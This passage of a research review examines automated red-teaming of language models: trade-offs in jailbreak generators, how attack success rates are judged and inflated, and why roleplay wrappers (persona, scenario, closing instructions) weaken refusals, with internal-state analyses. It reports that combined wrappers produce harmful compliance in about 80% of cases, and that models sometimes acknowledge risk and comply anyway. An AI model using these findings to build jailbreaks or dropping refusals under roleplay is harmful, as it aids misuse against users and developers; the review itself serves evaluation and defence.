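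Fidelity measures how closely the generated prompts resemble what real users write. It is based on perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Hu and colleagues measure perplexity with a small model trained on real users' prompts. If generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones, fidelity is 0.5.

Improving one measure can worsen another. A generator that relies on its most successful method raises its ASR but loses diversity, and one that uses odd phrasing loses fidelity. Hu and colleagues control this tradeoff in several ways, shown here with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

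| Version of the generator | Policies covered, of 14 | ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, asked for new topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, pushed towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained, with near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained, with near-duplicates removed and users' wording favoured | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

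To get new topics without training, they show the generator one of its successful prompts and ask for another on a different subject. To get more natural wording, they mix the generator's probabilities for the next word with those of a model trained on users' prompts:

(1 − α) · p_attack + α · p_user.

A larger α gives more weight to users' wording. The third row of the table uses α = 0.2. Both methods lower the attack success rate.

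Training uses pairs of prompts, one that worked and one that mostly failed, and teaches the generator to prefer the first. This raised the ASR by 35 points but reduced the number of topics and the fidelity. Hu and colleagues then drew the training pairs from a larger pool and removed near-duplicates, which nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the ASR by 3.7 points and the number of policies by one. There is a trade-off, but variety can increase with little loss of success. The version in the last row beats the untrained generator on every measure, although it succeeds less often than the version trained for success alone.

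The right balance depends on what the prompts are for. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage for discovering risks, diversity for producing safety-training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product would give real users unsafe answers. They chose the thresholds by hand and don't claim that the settings suit every use.

A more basic limitation of the diversity score is that it counts topics, not mechanisms. A generator could cover 346 topics and present every one as fiction. A developer who wanted to know whether it had tried a false premise would have to classify the finished prompts by mechanism.

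### Doing without seeds

Many methods start from seeds, which are existing harmful requests that the generator rewrites or disguises. Diao, Mou and colleagues (*AutoRed*, 2025) argue that the results stay close in meaning to the seeds and so miss risks that the seeds don't raise. They start from a persona, a short description of someone such as an engineer who maintains satellites, and have the generator write an indirect question that this person might ask. A small model called a verifier predicts how many of six target models would answer unsafely. The generator rewrites the low-scoring questions, and the high-scoring ones go into two test sets, Hard with 820 prompts and Medium with 6,342.

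Diao and colleagues represent each prompt as a vector that captures its meaning and measure distance as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. A higher score means the prompts differ more.

| Method | Distance from seeds | Distance between its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 0.745 | 0.291 |
| GCG | 0.776 | 0.470 |
| AutoDAN | 0.783 | 0.501 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.882 | 0.666 |
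| GPTFuzzer | 0.908 | 0.652 |
| AutoRed-Medium | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| AutoRed-Hard | 0.925 | 0.828 |

The first column supports the argument only in part. The three methods at the top stay closer to their seeds, but GPTFuzzer, which also uses seeds, moves further from them than AutoRed-Medium does. AutoRed has no seeds, so it is unclear which requests its prompts were compared with. Distance can also mislead, because wrapping a seed in a long template changes the vector even if the request stays the same. The second column is better evidence, since AutoRed's prompts differ more from one another than those of any seeded method do.

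Prompts written without a seed also succeed more often. AutoRed-Hard had an attack success rate of 81.8% against GPT-4o and 43.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 74.9% and 9.7% for ReNeLLM, the strongest seeded method against both. However, AutoRed-Hard contains only prompts that received the verifier's top score. Also, without a seed, the answer doesn't have to provide any particular harmful content, so a success can be quite mild. For example, in one prompt from the Medium set, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics.

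AutoRed also keeps a form of guidance. Unlike Jailbreak-Zero, which specifies the harm and leaves the manner open, it leaves the harm open and writes every question as if from a persona with a stated background, which is itself a mechanism. Diao and colleagues tested the effect of personas by generating 100,000 prompts with them and 100,000 without. A verifier then predicted how many of six models each prompt would work on. It gave a score of 5 or 6 to 373 prompts with personas and only 26 without. But more of the prompts with personas also scored zero (88,564, compared with 76,507). The verifier is fairly rough. When it predicted that a prompt would work on more than three models, it was right 68% of the time.

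The fourteenfold gain could be consistent with Jailbreak-Zero, where swapping the instructions changed almost nothing, because the two studies used different measures. Diao and colleagues counted how many good prompts a batch contained, while Hu and colleagues checked whether any of the best 30 worked. Guidance could make good prompts far more common without changing the second measure, if the unguided generator writes enough prompts to include a few good ones. The planner's results also fit this reading, since planning saved many queries but added few successes.

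### What guidance buys

If the goal is to find any failure at all, guidance mainly reduces the number of attempts needed, which is useful when the target is expensive to query or limits the number of queries. A developer with a capable generator and a cheap stand-in model can probably skip the list of mechanisms and sample widely. Using a list may be worse than having none if the method of choosing from it is poor.

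To cover the known mechanisms, a developer has to list them and make a fixed number of attempts with each, including those that seldom work. Selecting mechanisms by past success undermines this coverage because it shifts attempts away from the weak ones before the developer has a reliable estimate of their success rates. The developer also has to check that each finished prompt uses the mechanism assigned to it.

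Neither approach has a strong record of finding unknown mechanisms. AutoRedTeamer's agent proposed some attacks of its own, including one using obscure cultural references that succeeded on 48% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B, but the agent works from published research. Jailbreak-Zero could in principle find something new, though the strategies in its printed examples are familiar. AutoRed's prompts vary more in subject than in how they make the request. A free generator is still more likely to find a new mechanism, because it isn't confined to a list. The developer then needs to sort its successful prompts by mechanism and add any new mechanisms to the list for the next test.

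## How is a successful attack counted, and how can the count mislead?

The same attack on the same model can have a high or low attack success rate (ASR), depending on the judge's definition of success, the number of attempts per request and the choice of requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight published attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. One attack, which translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, had an ASR of 96.0% by one scoring method and 2.7% by another.

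### What the judge counts as unsafe

The 96.0% comes from keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The 2.7% comes from a language model following StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme that also asks how specific and convincing the answer is. Let r be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let s and c be ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. The score is

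z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8.

Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the score z is above 0.5, so an answer that doesn't refuse still needs at least 7 of the 10 available points. They read one target's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

Non-refusal is too weak a test of success, but the scoring methods can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside a layered science-fiction story, had a success rate of 66% by keywords, 37% by the StrongREJECT judge and zero by a trained classifier. The same classifier gave the translation attack 63%, so perhaps it misses harmful content in a story. *Red-Bandit* (2025) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o as judge, which often rated unsafe answers safe when their style looked harmless.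 A judge with that weakness would underestimate how well roleplay works.

Definitions of success also vary. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any response that isn't a refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and others require the response to fulfill the request's hazardous purpose. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer with specific, actionable steps. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, the human labellers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the content was wrong, such as malicious code that would not run. A judge also has to know what is true when scoring false-premise prompts, and may have to test the program when scoring code.

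### How many attempts are allowed

Suppose each attempt on a request has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 2.19% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9781²⁵, or about 42.5%. For the same attack, a paper would report 2.19% if it counts single attempts, but about 42.5% if it counts a request as broken when any of 25 attempts works.

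Published comparisons mix the two kinds of figure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, GCG. The paper scored its own method on the best of 392 answers per request, but scored GCG on only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, at least one of 392 independent answers will be unsafe 98% of the time.

The formula can't convert one kind of figure into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. A model may comply with one request on nearly every attempt and never with another, so 24 failed attempts at a request are evidence that the 25th will fail too. The table shows three ways a set of requests could average a 2.19% success rate per attempt.

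| How the chance of success varies between requests | Requests broken within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2.19% chance | 42.5% |
| Most requests have a very low chance, a few a much higher one | about 30% |
| 2.19% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 2.19% |

The middle row assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α = 0.4 and β = 17.9. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the variation between requests this way. The share of requests broken within N attempts is then

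ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For a given average, 42.5% is the most that 25 independent attempts per request can give. Attacks such as PAIR can exceed it because they revise each attempt in light of earlier ones, which is another way of not being independent.

The amount of variation also affects which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters in the request did worse on a single attempt than a trained attack generator called ADV-LLM. By 15 attempts it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Using 100 attempts per request, they could predict such figures with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate gave an error of 12 points, partly because the formula predicts no future successes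 for a request on which all 100 attempts failed.

Even the Beta curve doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100 attempts, which a single Beta curve can't represent. To compare attacks, a tester therefore needs the number of successes for each request, or at least results at several values of N.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many answers each could get per request. On the Vicuna model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt had a 64% success rate with up to 25 answers, while DeepInception had 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting method fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of its drop.

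Sampling many answers can produce a success even when the prompt contains no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged. With one answer each, no scoring method counted a success. With 100 answers each, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 50% by the StrongREJECT judge and about 42% by an informal reading. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model by sampling 50 answers to each of 160 plain prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% with about 50 attempts, though under a slightly different judge. An ASR for the best of N attempts is weak evidence about a mechanism unless the plain request also gets N attempts.

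Testers can also pick the best of several settings, such as the number of conversation rounds or the wording of a template. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the gap between the best setting's attack success rate and the average across all settings, along with the share of prompts for which the attack succeeded under at least one setting.

### Which prompts enter the count

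The 160 prompts just mentioned were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack at all. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and traced this to some that did not clearly break the policies. For example, one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activity clearly requested something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The earlier evaluation had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a failure to enforce the policy.

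Selecting prompts after generation has a similar effect, as it did with Rainbow Teaming's archive and AutoRed-Hard. Maple and colleagues also replace prompts that an attack has garbled with prompts from a different attack in the same class. This is reasonable for measuring the success rate of the class, but the rate no longer describes the original attack. They don't test the attacks on any model that helped create them, since prompts optimised against a model may work unusually well on it.

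### Whether a prompt still matches its label

Mechanism fidelity means that a prompt uses the technique it is labelled with, such as roleplay. A prompt can lack mechanism fidelity and still succeed as an attack. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, counted four successes by an automated attacker against Claude Haiku 5.5. All four were the same text, which stated the goal without disguise. The attack success rate (ASR) did not show this, and it was discovered only because three annotators labelled the finished text by technique.

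*PsychJail* (2026) comes closest to measuring fidelity directly. Its generator names a persuasion tactic with each message it writes, and two judges decide whether the message uses that tactic. After reinforcement learning, both judges found the named tactic in 85.7% of messages. They accepted only 1.9% to 6.8% of deliberately false labels, so they were not approving everything. But the generator chose its own tactics, which is probably easier than following one assigned by a tester.

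There appears to be no published agreement rate for prompts written on request as roleplay, false premises or unsafe-code constraints. Wang and colleagues have a language model label each prompt's style, but it must pick exactly one of eleven options, including roleplay, and many attacks fit more than one. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most jailbreak conversations several labels, and roleplay was part of a combined attack 331 times. Roleplay was not among the three techniques most often used alone, which appeared alone only 51, 41 and 36 times.

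A disguised prompt may also no longer ask for the original harm. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) tested this by showing GPT-4o disguised prompts and asking which of 22 harmful requests each contained. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time, which would fit 381 correct answers out of 440 (22 requests in each of 20 templates). The test is lenient because GPT-4o could match a prompt to the right request even if the prompt asked for a much milder version of the harm. The judge in *DARWIN* (2026) is stricter and rejects prompts that keep only part of the original aim or ask for general discussion of the topic instead of help.

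Labels assigned by a model need checking too. For *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), two experts sorted 300 prompts by the type of cyberattack requested, such as phishing or keylogging. The majority vote of several language models matched one expert on 54.2% of prompts and the other on 64.8%. Even where the experts agreed, the models matched them on only 71.1% of prompts. These labels describe the harm requested, and the mechanism a prompt uses might be easier or harder to recognise.

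### How often judges are wrong

A judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers it counts as unsafe, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsafe answers it misses. The *AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automated judges with human labels on 600 attempts against recent models. The judges agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time but missed nearly a quarter of the true successes. *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input, reports 90.8% agreement on 500 answers, and nearly all the errors were safe answers counted as unsafe.

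*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 answers. These appear to be shares of all 270 answers (10 and 26 of them). Dividing by the safe and unsafe answers separately, using the paper's precision figure, gives about 13% for each rate.

| Study | Answers checked | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
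| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% |

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a count. If α now stands for the true ASR, the ASR that the judge will report on average is

(1 − FNR) · α + FPR · (1 − α).

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. The leaderboard's judges would catch about 15 of those and wrongly flag about 23 of the 980 safe answers. The reported ASR would be 3.8%, nearly twice the true figure, and about six in ten of the counted successes would be false.

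| True ASR | Reported with the leaderboard's error rates | Reported with *SARSteer*'s error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 17.1% | 30.6% |
| 60% | 46.8% | 64.5% |

A judge overcounts successful attacks when the true attack success rate (ASR) is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FPR and FNR are its false-positive and false-negative rates, and undercounts them when the true ASR is above that threshold. The threshold is about 9% for the leaderboard's judges, so they overstate the ASR of a robust model and understate that of a weak one. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its success rates conservative lower bounds because its judge made more false negatives than false positives. But the judge's FPR and FNR were both about 13%, so the success rates are lower bounds only where the true ASR is above roughly half.

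Allowing many attempts multiplies the false positives. At an FPR of 2.3%, a request that never draws an unsafe answer would still have a 44% chance of at least one false success in 25 attempts, if the judge's errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in practice. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of counted successes that people confirmed. (This correction removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones the judge missed.)

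That paper's main claim, based on 6,642 human labels, is that automated judges do little better than a coin flip. People labelled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged, and the researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of them. This excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the result describes performance on hard cases, not the error rate over a whole test. The paper lists 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages. The counts fit its remark that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. If the counts are right, people confirmed only 22% of what the first judge had flagged.

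A judge's error rates also vary between models and subjects, which can distort a comparison even when everyone uses the same judge. The leaderboard's judges missed 33% of true successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. For two of the models tested in *MultiBreak* (2026), the attack success rates given by two newly released judges differed by about 30%. To compare roleplay with false premises, a developer would need the judge's error rates for each mechanism.

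### Whether the answer is any use

An answer can comply fully and still be wrong, because an attack may make the model worse at the task. Earlier work calls this loss the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are Anthropic researchers, measured it on five of the company's Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions with known answers, taken from five biology and science benchmarks, and compared accuracy with and without each jailbreak. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the others used techniques such as roleplay and prompt injection. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker might.

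Jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1%, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Much of this gap comes from ciphers that the weaker model can't decode. Jailbreaks based on roleplay and prompt injection also reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy substantially, but the stronger models lost less than 10%. Accuracy fell more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall. Across models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on knowledge. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

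Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model's answers less useful. That seems right for the attacks they tested, though they covered one family of models and assumed that harmless questions behave like harmful ones. Their jailbreaks were fixed templates that leave the question intact or encode it. A generator that rewrites the whole request could change its meaning, and they cite Nikolić and colleagues, who found losses of over 90% for PAIR and TAP on older models, so the small loss for Opus 4.6 may not carry over to such prompts.

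A counted success is evidence that a safeguard failed, and there is less reason than before to dismiss a strong model's answer as useless. But the count doesn't measure harm, which also depends on whether the answer is correct, what it adds to easily found information, and whether someone could act on it.

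## Why does roleplay make some models drop a refusal?

Roleplay could hide the harm in a dangerous request, so that the model treats it as part of a harmless story. Or the model could still distinguish the request from a harmless one and answer it anyway. Developers would need to fix the first problem by improving how the model recognises harm, and the second by giving its existing recognition more influence over the answer. The evidence, mostly from small open models, leans towards the second explanation.

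*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Every prompt states the harmful request openly, and only the text around it, which the paper calls a wrapper, varies.

### Taking the prompt apart

A wrapper has three parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario introduces the request as part of a situation. The closing instructions come after the request and set the task, the rules for the answer and its format. In the earlier oven example, the bad-tempered chef is the persona, the listener's call is the scenario, and "Reply in character" is a short closing instruction.

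Each of the three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a prompt, from the plain request to the full wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. When they removed a part, they kept the wording and order of the rest, so comparing two versions that differ in one part shows what that part adds.

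The requests came from two public benchmarks, 257 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. For each request, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. The main results cover Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a later extension adds Qwen3-14B. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and everything else. Partial help and help that followed a disclaimer both counted as harmful compliance.

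| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

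On their own, the persona, scenario and closing instructions add 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points. If the effects simply added up, the full wrapper would produce harmful compliance in

13.9 + 3.7 + 5.4 + 12.5 = 35.5%

of answers. The observed figure is 80.2%. Adding percentages is a crude way to combine effects, but multiplying the odds instead predicts only about 41%. Most of the wrapper's effect therefore comes from the combination.

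The same part can matter a little or a lot, depending on what else the prompt contains.

| Part added | To the plain request | With one other part present | With both others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | +31.2 (scenario), +24.5 (closing) | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 (persona), +39.4 (closing) | +29.3 |
| Closing instructions | +12.5 | +33.3 (persona), +46.5 (scenario) | +29.7 |

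Averaged over the six orders in which a writer could add the parts, the persona, which most people would think of as the roleplay, contributes the least, at about 15 points, compared with 24 for the scenario and 27 for the closing instructions. The gains in the last column are probably smaller than in the middle one because many answers were already harmful before the writer added the third part.

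The averages combine benchmarks with different results. The full wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.0% to 89.4% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 71.0% on HarmBench. Nearly all the harmful answers to plain requests came from HarmBench.

The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. Across the four models, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, and it had counted 8,001 of those as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the most that errors in the uncertain and "other" labels could change the results. Adding closing instructions to a scenario would still raise harmful compliance by at least 17.9 points, compared with the reported 53.7. But the interaction between those two parts, reported as 35.0 points without a persona, could be anywhere from −10.2 to 64.4. Either extreme would require a very unlikely pattern of errors. Still, the final labels have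 had no independent human audit, so the evidence that adding parts produces large gains is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the interaction.

In a later test, Llama-3.1-8B was given harmless requests in one wrapper with the persona removed, and the judge found harmful content in 31.4% of the answers. The researchers can't tell whether the model drifted into unsafe material or the judge was wrong. In either case, some of the harmful compliance under a wrapper may have little to do with the request inside it.

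### What "use roleplay" leaves open

A generator told only to use roleplay may write any of the seven wrapped versions, whose rates of harmful compliance ranged from 17.7% to 80.2%. Against these models, a generator that wrote a bare persona half the time and a full wrapper the other half would average about 49%, while one that always wrote the full wrapper would average about 80%. Developers using these two generators would each report an attack success rate for roleplay, but the 31-point gap would come from the generators, since the target models are the same.

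A low rate could also falsely reassure a developer. If the generator wrote only personas, the test shows little about how the target handles a persona inside a scenario with detailed instructions. To avoid this, the developer can specify the parts in the instruction to the generator and record which ones each finished prompt contains. When a prompt succeeds, the developer can also test the seven versions that omit one or more parts to see what the success depended on.

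These results fit the *AI Security Leaderboard*'s classification of a persona as a way to strengthen an attack. They also complicate the label. Closing instructions about task and format can go on any request, with or without a character, and by themselves they did more than the persona. Some of the success that papers credit to roleplay may therefore belong to the instructions about the answer. (Each part was a fixed block of text, though, so the numbers describe these particular personas and scenarios, and others could do better or worse.)

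Machine-written roleplay succeeded less often than the handwritten wrappers. Chowdhury and colleagues generated three prompts for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using a method modelled on GUARD, in which several language models take roles to write jailbreaks. At least one of the three prompts worked on 46% to 62% of requests, depending on the target. The full handwritten wrappers averaged 86% to 92% on the same three targets with one attempt each. The two tests differ in their requests and procedure, but the extra attempts should have favoured the machine-written prompts.

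### Where the refusal signal weakens

A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. Since the two requests in each pair share a topic and form, the difference should mostly reflect the harm.

Let r be this difference for plain prompts and δ the difference for wrapped ones. The researchers scored how much of the original difference survives the wrapper as

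ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the dot product and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong in its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means that nothing remains in that direction. They calculated the score over the words of the request and again over the markers that open the model's answer, which are the last tokens the model reads before it starts writing.

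The table gives AdvBench averages for the last quarter of each model's layers. It separates requests the model stopped refusing when the wrapper was added from those it still refused.

| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
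| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

While reading the request, the models still separate harmful from harmless requests almost as strongly as they do without the wrapper. By the start of the answer, only about a tenth of that separation remains in the original direction. The researchers call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the start of the answer shrinks to 29% of its original length, and its cosine with the original direction is 0.47. Multiplying the remaining length by the cosine gives roughly the score in the table.

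This is evidence against the idea that roleplay works by hiding the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite work by Qin and colleagues in which models acknowledged the safety risk in their written reasoning and then complied.

However, the score is stable at the request partly because of how the models are built, which makes the contrast between the two positions less striking. These models read from left to right, so closing instructions can't change the internal states at a request that comes before them. The score also falls to 0.30 or less when the model still refuses, so a weaker signal doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The gap between the last two columns is the part that tracks behaviour, and it persisted when the researchers used one common reference for both groups and excluded wrappers with few refusals.

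### Tests that restored refusal

To test whether these states influence the answer, Chowdhury and colleagues edited them without changing the prompt. In one test, which they call repair, they added the missing difference, r − δ, back to the states at the start of the answer. With the best settings, this restored refusals for up to 100% of the requests that had lost them. When they did the reverse and removed the original direction on plain prompts, the models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of the requests.

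These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they used to build them. The repair also depended on the wrapper. On Qwen3-14B, the best setting raised refusal by 99.2 points for the red-team wrapper but only 0.2 points for the military one.

In a stricter test, the researchers left the scenario in the prompt but shifted the states towards their average without it. They used separate requests to construct and evaluate this edit. When the prompt had no persona, harmful compliance fell by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. The same edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. This made it a poor safeguard, but the test still showed that these states affect refusal.

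When the prompt included a persona, the edit still cut harmful compliance by 68.1 points in Gemma, but by only 14.1 in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen3. Removing the internal trace of one part evidently doesn't remove the effects of the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, components that bring information from one position in the text to another. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without its scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads did not reproduce the reduction.

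The edit hardly changed refusals of harmless requests, but this doesn't show that it is much more selective. Only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests were useful under that wrapper before the edit, so there was little useful help to damage. Earlier analyses in the project had also used at least 230 of the 258 requests, so the test is not fully independent.

### How far a persona moves the model

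A model's default character is the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far other roles take a model from that default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal states as they answered. The axis is the average state of the default assistant minus the average state across the roles. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the assistant end, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

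The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the personas. Shifting the models' internal states towards the assistant end reduced the harmful answers. After the shift, the models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless, so counting refusals would miss most of the improvement.

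Personas seem to have a much larger effect in Lu and colleagues' study than in the eight-version experiment, where a persona alone added 3.7 points. The most likely reason is the choice of character. Lu and colleagues used personas whose outlook suits the harmful request, such as an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Most of the wrappers in Chowdhury and colleagues' study use professional roles such as analysts, which Lu and colleagues place near the assistant end of the axis. The studies also differ in their models, questions and judges. If the choice of character does explain the gap, a generator's instructions should specify the kind of persona to write, because analyst and criminal personas would test different weaknesses. That explanation would also suggest that some roleplay jailbreaks succeed without moving the model far from its default character, though neither study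 tested this directly.

Distance along the axis only partly predicts whether an answer will be harmful. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had the models answer an innocent question in a role, then asked a harmful one on the next turn. The correlation between distance from the assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are similarly far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

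The researchers also used the axis to build a safeguard called activation capping. If h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, a state with a value of 2 along the axis moves up to 5, while a state with a value of 7 stays the same. The cap is therefore a minimum, despite its name. The researchers set it at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded across roles and ordinary answers, which is close to the assistant's typical value. They applied it at several layers at once.

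On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping had a better trade-off than the edits that made Gemma refuse nearly everything, although the researchers chose the setting after comparing many. But a 60% cut to a success rate between 65.3% and 88.5% leaves roughly 26% to 35%, well above the rate for the questions alone.

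*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis, though not as the only possible one, to measure how a model shifts between acting as an assistant and roleplaying. It reports that some internal features push a model towards or away from roleplay even though they are barely active when the model acts as an assistant. The same features affect whether the model writes as an assistant or tells a story, which suggests that playing a character uses some of the same mechanisms as writing fiction.

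### The same persona can help or hinder an attack

Developers and users often give a model a role for ordinary reasons, such as tutoring or translation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how such roles affect attacks designed without them. They kept the attack text the same and put one of five personality descriptions into the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The descriptions follow the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology.

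The experiments used 50 harmful requests, seven open models and three attacks. The attacks were PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks through repeated selection; and LAA, which refines its prompt using the probabilities the target model assigns to possible next words. The table gives LAA's success rates on four of the models.

| Target | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
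|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

Every persona helped the attack on Llama-2-7B and hindered it on Llama-3.1-8B. The effect also varied with the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised LAA's success by 56 points, from 1 of 50 requests to 29, but added only 4 points to PAIR's and nothing to AutoDAN's. The 56-point rise is too large to be noise, but the smaller differences may be noise because each success counts for 2 points.

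Without an attack, the harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under every persona. This agrees with the eight-version experiment, in which a persona had little effect by itself but much more in combination.

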